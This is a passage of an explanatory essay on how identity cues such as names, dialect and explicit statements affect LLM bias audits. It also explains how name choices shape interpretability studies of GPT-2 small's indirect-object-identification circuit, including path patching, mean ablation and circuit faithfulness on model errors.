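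Tonneau and colleagues also classified each cue's result as favouring Black users, favouring White users or showing parity, and compared it with the most common verdict for that task and model. The cue's verdict differed from the most common one in 23 of 71 cases for race (32.4%) and 14 of 62 for gender (22.6%). They conclude that an audit using a single cue would misstate the direction of the difference in a quarter to a third of cases.

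This probably overstates the problem. A cue that shows parity counts as disagreeing if most cues show a small gap, and the most common verdict isn't necessarily right. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were name lists, so names made up a large part of that majority.

Many of the reversals are small too. Llama's salary ratios ranged from 0.994 to 1.015, which on a $90,000 salary means between $540 less and $1,350 more for Black users. With so many responses, even differences this small can be statistically significant. OLMo had the widest range of salary ratios, from 0.920 to 1.006.

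Other studies also found that an audit's verdict depends on the identity cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 24 combinations of task and attribute (race, gender or age). Names in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, produced a significant difference between groups in only one combination, compared with nine for human conversations and twenty for explicit statements in the user's message. An auditor who relied on names in the system prompt would have found little evidence of bias. The study used only five names per group, so it is not a test of names in general.

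*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a much larger reversal. All 19 models judged people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But when given short self-introductions in AAVE and in standard English, all 19 judged the AAVE writers hireable less often, by an average of 30.5 points.

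Törnberg suspects overcorrection, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also suggests, but mainly of the kind of bias that is easiest to audit. Consistent with this, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. But the dialect test changes the applicant's own writing. The models also rated the AAVE texts far lower for professional tone, so they may have been penalising informal writing rather than race inferred from it.

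### How often a model recognises the group

Names may produce small gaps because models often fail to connect the names with a race. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by showing each model the same prompts and asking it to classify the user as Black, White or Unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue that each model classified as Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
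|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names from voter records | 11.2 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Names from Elder and Hayes | 4.7 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Names from a third list | 4.7 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| Earlier conversation (two sources) | 0.1 and 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The voter list includes names such as Jadarius and Quanisha, while the Black names from Elder and Hayes include Andre, Jackson and Maya. GPT-5.2 recognised the first list about four times as often as the second. Yet the two lists produced almost the same shifts, which is another sign that the shifts had little to do with race.

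The low percentages partly reflect how the researchers asked the question. They told the model to choose, if unsure, whichever race was more plausible given language patterns in the U.S. population, which probably favours White. Llama and OLMo classified nearly every prompt without a cue as White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered Unknown.

Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, asked a simpler question and got much higher figures. Given Florida voters' full names and counties, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 81.7% of Black voters, and GPT-4.1-mini 48.9%. The surnames and counties helped, and the models were different, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But first names clearly contributed, since GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points without them. Models can contain a good deal of information about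 a name that they don't output when the name appears in a memory line above a question about weight loss.

### The wording that comes with a cue

Cues also differ in how much they change the text. A question with no cue averaged 42 words, and a name added about six. An earlier conversation brought the total to 182 or 288 words, depending on the source, and made the tone much more positive. Tonneau and colleagues compared the texts using the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the school grade needed to read a text. Conversations raised it by about five grades and names by a little over one, while AAVE lowered it by 0.65.

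OLMo's results suggest that wording can affect a model's answers even when the model does not identify the user's race. OLMo never classified an AAVE prompt as coming from a Black user, but it recommended salaries 8% lower for questions in AAVE than for the same questions in standard English.

When the signal of identity is a conversation, the result depends a good deal on its topic. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added advice questions to real conversations and found that a model recommended higher salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of job searches. Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. A gap between age groups can therefore arise even if the model infers nothing about age, much as a penalty for long or rare names could produce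 a racial gap. But topic isn't the whole explanation, because the influence of users' demographic traits fell by only about 14% when the analysis included topic.

### Inferred race and cued race

To compare the two mechanisms, Tonneau and colleagues estimated a regression for each model and task. Leaving out the terms for unknown race and for prompts without a cue, it has the form

*Y* = *α*ᵢ + *β* · (model infers Black) + *γ* · (cue signals Black) + *δ* · (reading grade) + error.

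The term *α*ᵢ gives each question its own baseline, so the regression compares versions of the same question. The coefficient *β* is the difference associated with the model classifying the user as Black instead of White, and *γ* is the difference associated with a Black cue instead of a White one.

For GPT-5.2's salary advice, *β* was $1,239 and *γ* was $238, both in favour of Black users. For Llama, they were $427 and $164. Inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of the nine regressions, and in all seven its coefficient was larger in absolute value than that of cued race. Reading grade was significant in all nine. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the models' answers follow the models' own inferences more closely than the race the researcher meant to signal.

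This is weaker evidence than a name swap because the researchers chose the cue but not the inference drawn from it. Explicit statements made up only about 2% of the prompts but accounted for a disproportionate share of the Black classifications, while conversations made up 39% of the prompts and accounted for very few of those classifications. So *β* partly compares explicit statements and distinctive names with conversations, which differ from them in many other ways.

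The estimates also depend on which other variables the regression includes. For OLMo's legal advice, adding reading grade changed *β* from −0.017 to 0.048. When Tonneau and colleagues added sentence structure, sentiment and other features of the text, inferred race remained significant in only four of the nine regressions.

They also acknowledge that asking a model to classify a user doesn't measure its internal state. The answer may depend on how the question is worded, and the model may use information that doesn't appear in its answer. Researchers can measure activations instead. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared a model's activations for conversations with and without cues such as cultural references and slang. For some cues, the size of the change in activations correlated strongly (up to 0.87) with the change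 in the films the model recommended. They didn't test names, though, and a large change in activations isn't necessarily about race.

### What a null name audit means

Suppose a model changes its score by *δ* whenever it identifies an applicant as Black, and otherwise ignores race. If it identifies a share *p*_B of Black names and *p*_W of White names as Black, the audit measures

gap = (*p*_B − *p*_W) · *δ*.

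For the names from Elder and Hayes, *p*_B is about 5% and *p*_W is just under 2%, based on Llama's classifications. At those rates, a 10-point penalty for Black applicants would produce a gap of only about 0.3 points, which an audit could easily miss. If the prompts stated each applicant's race explicitly, nearly the full 10 points would appear. This calculation is simplified, because a model may respond somewhat to a name without classifying the person as Black.

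How much the weak signal matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. A real applicant called Lakisha gives the model the same weak signal, so a precise null result suggests that her name won't put her at a disadvantage. It is much weaker evidence about how the model would treat an applicant whose race it recognised. Real applications can also reveal race through dialect, membership of an organisation or an earlier conversation, none of which a name audit tests.

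A null result is stronger evidence against bias if the model recognises the person's group. Young and Matthews's pain study is more informative here than most name audits because some of its prompts stated the patient's race outright and the differences were still small.

Explicit statements of race could also exaggerate or hide the bias that applicants usually face. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement of identity as a request to tailor its answer. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had models play people from different groups, and explicit labels led to more stereotyped self-descriptions than names did. A model might also have learned to avoid visible discrimination when a prompt mentions race.

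### From associations to decisions

A model may associate a name with a social group without that association affecting its decisions. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* with thirty Chilean surnames, of which ten were elite surnames associated with wealthy families in Santiago, ten were common, and ten were rare but had no particular status. The study included the rare surnames to check whether models were responding to rarity instead of class.

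The study measured associations by giving eight models only a surname and having them divide 100 probability points among universities or schools of different status. It measured decisions by having the models score applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The same profiles appeared with elite and common surnames, and the prompts set out the relevant evidence and how to weigh it.

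| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Extra decision points for elite surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 |

(Both columns compare elite surnames with common ones.)

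Elite surnames also received more high-status points than rare surnames in every model, so rarity doesn't explain the associations. But for five models, equivalence tests ruled out an effect on decisions as large as 0.10 standard deviations. The two GPT models' results were too noisy to rule out an effect of that size. Llama 4 Maverick showed a small advantage for elite surnames, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

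Across models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.201. With only eight models, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Most of the decision effects were also close to zero, which left little variation to correlate. Gemini's result is more informative because it had the strongest association but almost no decision effect.

The study also shows how much a model's stated inference depends on the question. When the prompt allowed models to say that a surname was not enough information, GPT-5.4 Mini said so every time, despite the 40.80-point difference in its answers when it had to choose. Likewise, a model that answers "Unknown" when asked about a user's race may still associate the user's name with a race.

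An earlier study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found a closer link between associations and decisions. GPT-4 matched words to groups and then made a related decision, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. Each one-unit rise in the association score, which runs from −1 to 1, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

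A link is more likely in that experiment because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word choices could have influenced the decision that followed. It also had to assign different roles to two people with little relevant evidence about either. When Bai and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about one person instead, the bias was much weaker. Abdullah X's models had detailed evidence and explicit weights for it, and Gemini's scores followed the intended ranking almost perfectly, so a surname could have had little effect on them. In a smaller test without the weights, no elite advantage remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the profiles still contained the same evidence. Associations with a name may well have more influence when a prompt contains little other evidence.

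## What do names do in a circuit study?

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model only has to detect which name occurs twice, so what the names convey about people shouldn't matter. Names still affect what a circuit study can find, because researchers look for the circuit by replacing them.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 along with common places and objects. They used two versions of every template, one for each order of the first two names. Otherwise the right answer would always have been in the same position, and they couldn't have told whether the model was detecting repetition or just favouring that position.

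Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of them. The right name's probability averaged only 49% because the model also assigns probability to other continuations, presumably words like "the", which the logit difference doesn't measure.

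### One sentence through the circuit

The proposed circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. They move information between a few places in the sentence, chiefly the first "John", the second "John" and the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. The main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" because it is the same token. They record that the token has occurred before, and where.
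2. At "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend mostly to the second "John" and bring this information to the end of the sentence. There it reduces the attention that the heads in the next step pay to "John".
3. Also at "to", three name-mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy them into the prediction. With "John" suppressed, most of their attention goes to "Mary" (0.59 on average), so they raise the logit for "Mary".

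To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

A second way to detect the repetition uses two previous-token heads and four induction heads. At "went", the word after the first "John", the previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John". When "John" occurs again, the induction heads match it to this record and attend to "went". In ordinary text, this mechanism helps a model continue a repeated phrase by predicting that "went" will follow "John" again. Here its output seems to serve as another pointer to the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

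The other ten heads are two negative name movers and eight backup name movers. The negative name movers attend to names as the ordinary ones do, but they lower the logit of whatever they attend to, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. The backup name movers mostly matter when the researcher ablates the three ordinary ones. They then compensate so well that the logit difference drops by only 5%, so someone who ran only that ablation would conclude that the ordinary name movers hardly matter.

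### Where the replacement names come in

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. At each stage, they compared the original sentence with one that kept the grammar but replaced the two names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated, for example "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

Their method, path patching, is a form of activation patching that follows a head's influence along chosen routes. To test whether a head affects the prediction directly, a researcher would:

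1. run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head
2. run it on the Mary and John sentence again, giving the head under study its output from the Alice, Bob and Charlie sentence and holding every other head at its original output
3. measure how far the logit difference falls.

If the other heads could change, some would change in response to the altered head, and the result would mix that head's direct effect with theirs. To test a head's effect on a later head instead, the researcher records the altered input that reaches the later head, then runs the model again with only that input changed.

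Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Replacing the output of any one of three heads in the model's later layers greatly reduced the logit difference, and these heads turned out to be the name movers. Replacing the output of either of two other heads greatly increased it, and these were the negative name movers. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that influence where the name movers attend, found the S-inhibition heads, and kept working back through the model in the same way.

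The direction of copying also matters. Copying values from the three-name sentence into the original run tests whether a head's normal output is necessary. Copying in the other direction tests whether that output is enough to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that these tests can find different components. If two heads can each do the job alone, as with name movers and their backups, disrupting one may have little effect, while restoring either one has a visible effect. But restoring a name mover's original output should bring back the preference for "Mary" even if the S-inhibition heads before it are still processing Alice, Bob and Charlie, so the restoration test would miss the S-inhibition heads.

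Wang and colleagues also used the three-name sentences to test the finished circuit. To see how well its 26 heads perform alone, they had to disable the other heads. Setting those heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's usual output. They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output at a given position with its average at that position over many three-name sentences from the same template.

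Write *F*(*M*) for the full model's average logit difference and *F*(*C*) for the average when everything outside the circuit is ablated in this way. They found that

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 0.46,

which is 13% of the full model's 3.56. By this measure of faithfulness, the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

In that figure, "everything outside the circuit" means the other attention heads. Each layer also has an MLP, a component that processes each position separately, and Wang and colleagues left all of these intact. When they ablated every MLP after the first, the full model's logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name.

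A small gap also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A version with only 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. But when the researchers removed the same heads from both, the model did much better than this smaller circuit, which showed that it was incomplete. The 26-head circuit usually passed this check, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart. The 26-head circuit also failed all three strict tests that Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues later applied to it in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024).

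### What averaging over names leaves in place

Averaging over sentences with three different names lets mean ablation remove information that an average over ordinary IOI sentences would keep. Suppose a head outputs 10 if a name repeats and 0 if none does. A name repeats in every IOI sentence, so the head's average over those sentences is 10, and replacing its output with that average changes nothing. The head then appears irrelevant even if the whole task depends on it. Its average over sentences with three different names is 0, so replacing its output with that average removes the information that a name repeats.

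In general, a head's output on a sentence *x* is the sum of a constant part *c*, its average over the reference sentences, and a part *v*(*x*) that varies:

*h*(*x*) = *c* + *v*(*x*).

Mean ablation replaces this with *c*. It keeps whatever is the same in all the reference sentences and removes what distinguishes one from another. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the names but keep the grammar. They took a separate average for each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

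But the names on a list also have things in common, and these end up in *c* too. Wang and colleagues' names are all single-token English first names. If a head outside the circuit helps the model recognise that a word is an English first name, mean ablation may leave its contribution in place. The circuit would then score well partly because of a head it doesn't include.

The same could happen with gender. If every name on the list were a man's, a head that responded only to gender would have the same output on every prompt, so ablating it would do no harm. With a mixed list, its output would vary, and ablation would remove that variation. If the model then did worse, the researcher would have to add the head to the circuit. Two researchers using different lists could therefore propose different circuits for the same task in the same model. This possibility follows from the method and doesn't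 show that GPT-2 small has such a head.

Some researchers fill in the missing values from a single altered sentence instead of an average. Shi and colleagues describe this as symmetric token replacement, in which key words are replaced with others of similar meaning. The filled-in values then depend on which names are swapped. Replacing Mary with Carlos, for example, changes both the gender and the ethnicity the name suggests, whereas Alice keeps the gender the same.

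### What each swap isolates

Swapping in three unrelated names changes everything the task depends on, so it is useful for finding the relevant heads but shows little about what each one does. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what a component tracks and wide ones for confirming a whole circuit. They list several ways to change the names in an IOI sentence and the property each can be used to trace.

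Wang and colleagues used narrower swaps to find out what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The signal could identify the repeated name (avoid "John") or its position (avoid the second of the two names). Both signals would favour "Mary" in the original sentence, so the researchers had to change the names to tell the two signals apart.

The table shows their swaps applied to the Mary and John sentence. For each swap they tested, they copied the output of the S-inhibition heads from the altered sentence into a run on the original. The right answer in the original is still "Mary", so a negative number means that the model now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary". The last two rows are swaps from Heimersheim and Nanda's list that were not part of this experiment.

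| Names in the altered sentence, in order | Right answer there | What differs from Mary, John, John | Logit difference after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Mary | Nothing | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Alice | Which names occur | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which of the two names repeats | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | Where the repeated name first occurs | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | Alice | Which names occur, and where the repeated one first occurs | −1.96 |
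| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which of the two names repeats, and where it first occurs | −3.16 |
| Mary, John, Charlie | None | Whether a name repeats | – |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | Which names occur, and whether one repeats | – |

The second row is the study's best evidence that names work as interchangeable labels. The S-inhibition heads' output came from a sentence about Alice and Bob, yet the model kept 69% of its preference for "Mary". Evidently much of the signal concerns position, as in "avoid the second name", so it still applies when the names change.

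The fourth row keeps the original names but puts John first. The copied signal now amounts to avoiding the first name, which is "Mary" in the original sentence, so the model switches to "John". Changing the order of the two names disrupted the model's answer more than replacing both did.

Wang and colleagues summarise the results with a simple formula. Let *p* be 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. Let *t* be 1 if the repeated name is the original one, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is the other name. Then

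logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*.

The average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values exceed the formula's predictions by 0.14 to 0.45, so there may also be a small preference for the right name that doesn't depend on either signal.

The position signal seems to reflect the distance between the two occurrences of the name rather than their place in the text. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition outputs with those from sentences with longer openings, which shifted every name by the same amount, the logit difference barely changed (from 3.56 to 3.57).

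They also repeated the experiment on the duplicate-token and induction heads, one step earlier in the circuit. Altering the position signal there reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. At this stage, the heads transmit the repeated name's position and almost no information about its identity.

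Small differences between swaps are easy to overlook. One row of Heimersheim and Nanda's table describes a swap that changes the order of the names but not who gives and who receives (John, Mary, John in the table above). Their example instead swaps the two names throughout the sentence, which also changes the giver (John, Mary, Mary). In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the first swap reversed the model's preference and the second didn't, so a researcher who confused them could draw the wrong conclusion about a head.

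Labels can also be misleading when studies use the same one for different substitutions. The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes eight altered versions of each sentence, one of them labelled ABC, a label Wang and colleagues also use. But the MIB version replaces only the giver's name in the second clause, so "As Carl and Maria left the consulate, Carl gave a fridge to" becomes "As Carl and Maria left the consulate, Gene gave a fridge to". Wang and colleagues' version would replace all three names with new ones.

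The two versions may give similar logit differences. On the MIB version, a name mover should favour neither Carl nor Maria, and with three new names it contributes to neither name's logit. The probability of "Maria" could differ a good deal, though, because only the MIB version still contains a "Maria" for the name mover to copy.

### Why the names are single tokens

Patching and mean ablation both require names of equal token length. Patching requires later words to stay in the same positions, and mean ablation averages over many sentences position by position. If some names had two tokens, the average for one position would mix the second token of those names with the word after a one-token name. Wang and colleagues therefore used one-token words for the names, places and objects.

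Averaging requires every sentence from a template to line up, whereas patching between two sentences requires only those two to match. This lets Mueller and colleagues' benchmark include objects that are several tokens long, such as "picture frame" and "piece of sandpaper", because a sentence and its altered versions always contain the same object. The names are the only words that change, so they are the only ones that have to match in length.

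The other reason is that the task ends with the model predicting one token. If a tokenizer splits Emilee into "Emi" and "lee", that prediction can include only "Emi". If the other person is Emilio, split into "Emi" and "lio", the right and wrong answers have the same first token, so the logit difference is zero even if the model processes the sentence correctly. A researcher could avoid this by scoring whole names or choosing names with different first tokens, but using only one-token names is simpler.

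The rule also simplifies the task. When each name is one token, a duplicate-token head can detect a repeated name by finding an identical token. When names have several tokens, two different names can share one, so a repeated token is not enough to show that a name was repeated. A study that leaves out these longer names doesn't test any mechanism the model has for handling them.

In a study of several models, each name has to be a single token in all of them, so adding a model can rule out more names. Each of Mueller and colleagues' 166 names is a single token in all the models they tested.

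### Which names pass the filter

Since single-token names are disproportionately White and male, the filter should skew a list in that direction. Suppose a researcher starts with equal numbers of names for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic men and women, and keeps only those that are one token in BERT. Based on Wolfe and Caliskan's figures, men's names would rise from 50% of the list to about 72%, and Black women's names would fall from 12.5% to about 3%. The percentages would be different for GPT-2. If researchers start with a list of popular names, most of which are already single tokens, the skew comes mainly from the starting list.

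Nobody seems to have measured the gender, ethnic associations or frequency of the names in IOI datasets, so we can only infer their overall skew from research on tokenization. Looking at the names gives a rough check on that inference.

Wang and colleagues' paper describes its list only as 100 English first names. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* reran the task with the original list and mentions Lisa, Katie, Alicia, Michelle, Samantha and Lindsay, so the list includes at least some women's names.

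The MIB names fit the expected pattern better. Thirty-two of the benchmark's published sentences and their altered versions contain 62 different names. Ten are clearly women's names (Ann, April, Hope, Jane, Joy, Maria, Mary, Rose, Sarah and Summer). Several others, such as Jean, Jess and Taylor, could be either men's or women's, and most of the rest are men's. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment used Brad, Matthew and Sarah as White names, but it used none of the 62 as Black names. Only Maria and Jesus have an obvious Hispanic association.

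Many of these names have other uses. April and August are months, London is a city, Anderson and Wilson are better known as surnames, and Hope, Joy, Rose, Sky, Summer and Will are ordinary words. This is expected, because a tokenizer's vocabulary is built from frequency counts that include uses of a string that are not names. Counting how often "Will" or "August" occurs in a training text would therefore greatly overstate its frequency as a name. It is also unclear to what extent a model treats "August" as a person when it processes "August gave a plant to".

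Names with well-known bearers also remain a problem. In one MIB sentence, Cal and Jesus went to a college that "had a nail", and the model has to say who received the nail. The right answer is "Jesus", but an association between Jesus and nails could make that answer more likely even if the circuit contributed nothing.

Studies of the IOI task can use quite different names. Muhia (2022), in *Dataset Release*, published sentences based on Wang and colleagues' templates. Ten consecutive sentences in that dataset contain 19 different names, of which only David and Lee are usually men's. The others include Agnes, Geneva, Leona, Loretta and Mildred, several of which probably sound old-fashioned to American readers. Ten sentences are too few to describe the whole list of names.

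### What the average logit difference can hide

A skewed list doesn't necessarily bias the main measure. Suppose GPT-2 small gives "Lisa" a fixed advantage of *b* over "Katie" in every sentence, perhaps because Lisa is more frequent, and that the circuit adds *r* to whichever name is right. The logit differences are then

*r* + *b* when "Lisa" is right, and
*r* − *b* when "Katie" is right.

If both cases are equally common, the average is *r*, and the fixed advantage cancels out. Drawing names at random for both roles makes the cases about equally common. A name audit has no equivalent way to cancel the advantage if one group's names are more frequent.

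The cancellation works only for the average. With *r* = 3.56 and *b* = 2, the logit differences are 5.56 and 1.56, so the model is right in both cases. If *b* were 4, the model would be wrong whenever the answer was "Katie", but the average would still be 3.56. The share of correct answers for this pair would reveal the problem, but a few such pairs hardly affect the share for the whole list. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* looked at the full distribution over about 9 million sentences and found that the model preferred the wrong name in 1.3% of them, with Lisa and Katie among the worst pairs.

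## Does a circuit found with one set of names explain others?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by comparing its average logit difference with the full model's. This comparison can hide failures on individual prompts, just as the model's own average can. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4 on 95 prompts and −2 on another five, where it gives the wrong name. Its average is 3.7. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.7 on all 100 prompts matches this average and gives the same name as the model 95% of the time. But it gives the right name on all five prompts that the model gets wrong. If those five prompts share a name, the circuit leaves out whatever the model does differently with that name.

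Averaging can also keep researchers from finding the relevant components. Automated methods estimate how much each component, or each connection between components, matters on each prompt, then average these estimates across prompts and keep the components or connections with the highest averages. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference in five prompts out of 100 and nothing in the others has an average effect of 0.1, so it ranks below a head that adds 0.3 every time. If a head adds 2 for some names and subtracts 2 for equally many others, its average effect is zero.

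### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored circuits separately on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and prompts it gets wrong. They generated 100,000 IOI prompts from 15 templates, with the names in both orders, and took whichever of the two names had the higher logit as the model's answer. The model was wrong on 884 prompts. They then mean-ablated everything outside each of four circuits and checked how often the circuit chose the same name as the model.

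| Circuit | Size | Same name when the model is right | Same name when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

(The last three are automated methods for finding circuits.)

On most of the prompts where the model prefers the wrong name, each of the four circuits prefers the right one, so it reproduces fewer of the model's errors than a coin flip would. The usual average does not show this for the 26-head circuit, which scores 0.956, where 1 is a perfect match.

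All three automated methods were designed to match the model's output probabilities, including on prompts where the model is wrong. But the model was wrong on only about 1% of the prompts used to find the circuits. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC, the resulting circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

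The rarity of wrong answers in the examples used to find a circuit does not fully explain why the circuit matches a smaller share of them. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of those examples, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Errors could also be harder to reproduce because the model tends to prefer them by only a small margin, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers preferred by equally small margins. This made little difference for the 26-head circuit (94.9% agreement on correct answers and 14.8% on errors). For the EAP-IG circuit, agreement on correct answers fell to 81.9%, so small margins explain a good part of its gap between correct answers and errors.

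### What the missing errors depend on

Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to the 26-head circuit, each at a particular position in the sentence, to find out what the circuit lacked. They searched with one set of name pairs and chose the final version with another. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to testing a circuit on new names, although a name could still appear in both sets, paired with different names.

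The final version had 63 additions to the original circuit. Both were tested on 26,000 further prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors, and the extended one reproduced 75.1%. Agreement with the model on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

A circuit can reproduce more of the model's errors by making more errors overall. Zhang and colleagues therefore shifted the original circuit's output towards the repeated name until it lost as many correct answers as the extended circuit had. The shifted circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the model's errors. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41%. So the chosen additions seem to help determine which prompts the model gets wrong.

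The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original. One error that Zhang and colleagues traced is on "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the model prefers "Courtney" to "Sara". In each of the 137 prompts, they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object's position with what that position would have held if the object had been "snack", and left the rest of the computation on the original prompt. This restored the right name in 107 cases.

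Much of the object's influence passes through the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the model away from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues held those heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Copying the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit also reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

The representation of the correct name had a smaller effect. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and attends most where they match best. The extended circuit restored five first-layer heads at the position of the correct name, and their output changed the keys there. As a result, the name movers attended less to the correct name and the negative name movers attended more to it. Both changes favour the wrong answer. Copying only these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors,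 while changing the keys at other positions reproduced none.

(The counts of 107, 120 and 35 come from separate experiments on the same prompts, so they overlap and don't sort the errors into types.)

Two of the five restored heads are duplicate-token heads that were already in the circuit, but only at the second mention of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had no reason to include them at the other name if the heads only detected repetition. Evidently the heads also affect how the model represents a name that occurs once.

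These 35 errors are the study's best evidence that a circuit can fail because of how the model represents particular names. But a first-layer head can also draw on the words before a name, so the name may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the names were rare or had anything else in common.

The importance of the object also complicates the comparison in the table above. Zhang and colleagues' replacement sentences had three different names, but their objects and places could also differ from the original. Ablation therefore removed information about the bone and the hospital, as well as the names, from the heads outside the circuit. If every replacement sentence had used the original object, those heads would have kept its influence, and the circuits might have reproduced more of the errors.

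### The trouble with keys

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that the object had a much larger effect. They gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts with 29 first names, eight objects and eight places. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Across five randomly generated sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75% and 93%.

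These rates are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' error rate of under 1%. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence freely and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. A continuation starting with "the" counted as a failure, even if the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". "The keys to" is often followed by "the house" or "the car", so many of these failures may not involve the wrong person.

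They also looked for a cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. One feature was on average 56 times as strong on failed prompts as on successful ones. Its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys, which suggests a neat explanation, that the model may confuse door keys with encryption keys and lose track of the names.

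But when Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, the model got two of the 45 prompts right instead of three. The feature marks the presence of the word "keys", but it doesn't seem to cause the failures, at least by itself. Several features together might cause them, or something in an earlier layer might. In the other four sets of prompts, a different feature had the strongest association with failure.

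Some names, such as April and Will, also have second meanings and might cause similar problems. This experiment is too small to show whether they do, because each of the 29 names was the right answer in only about ten of the 300 prompts on average. The analysis also breaks failures down by object and template but not by name.

### When both names repeat

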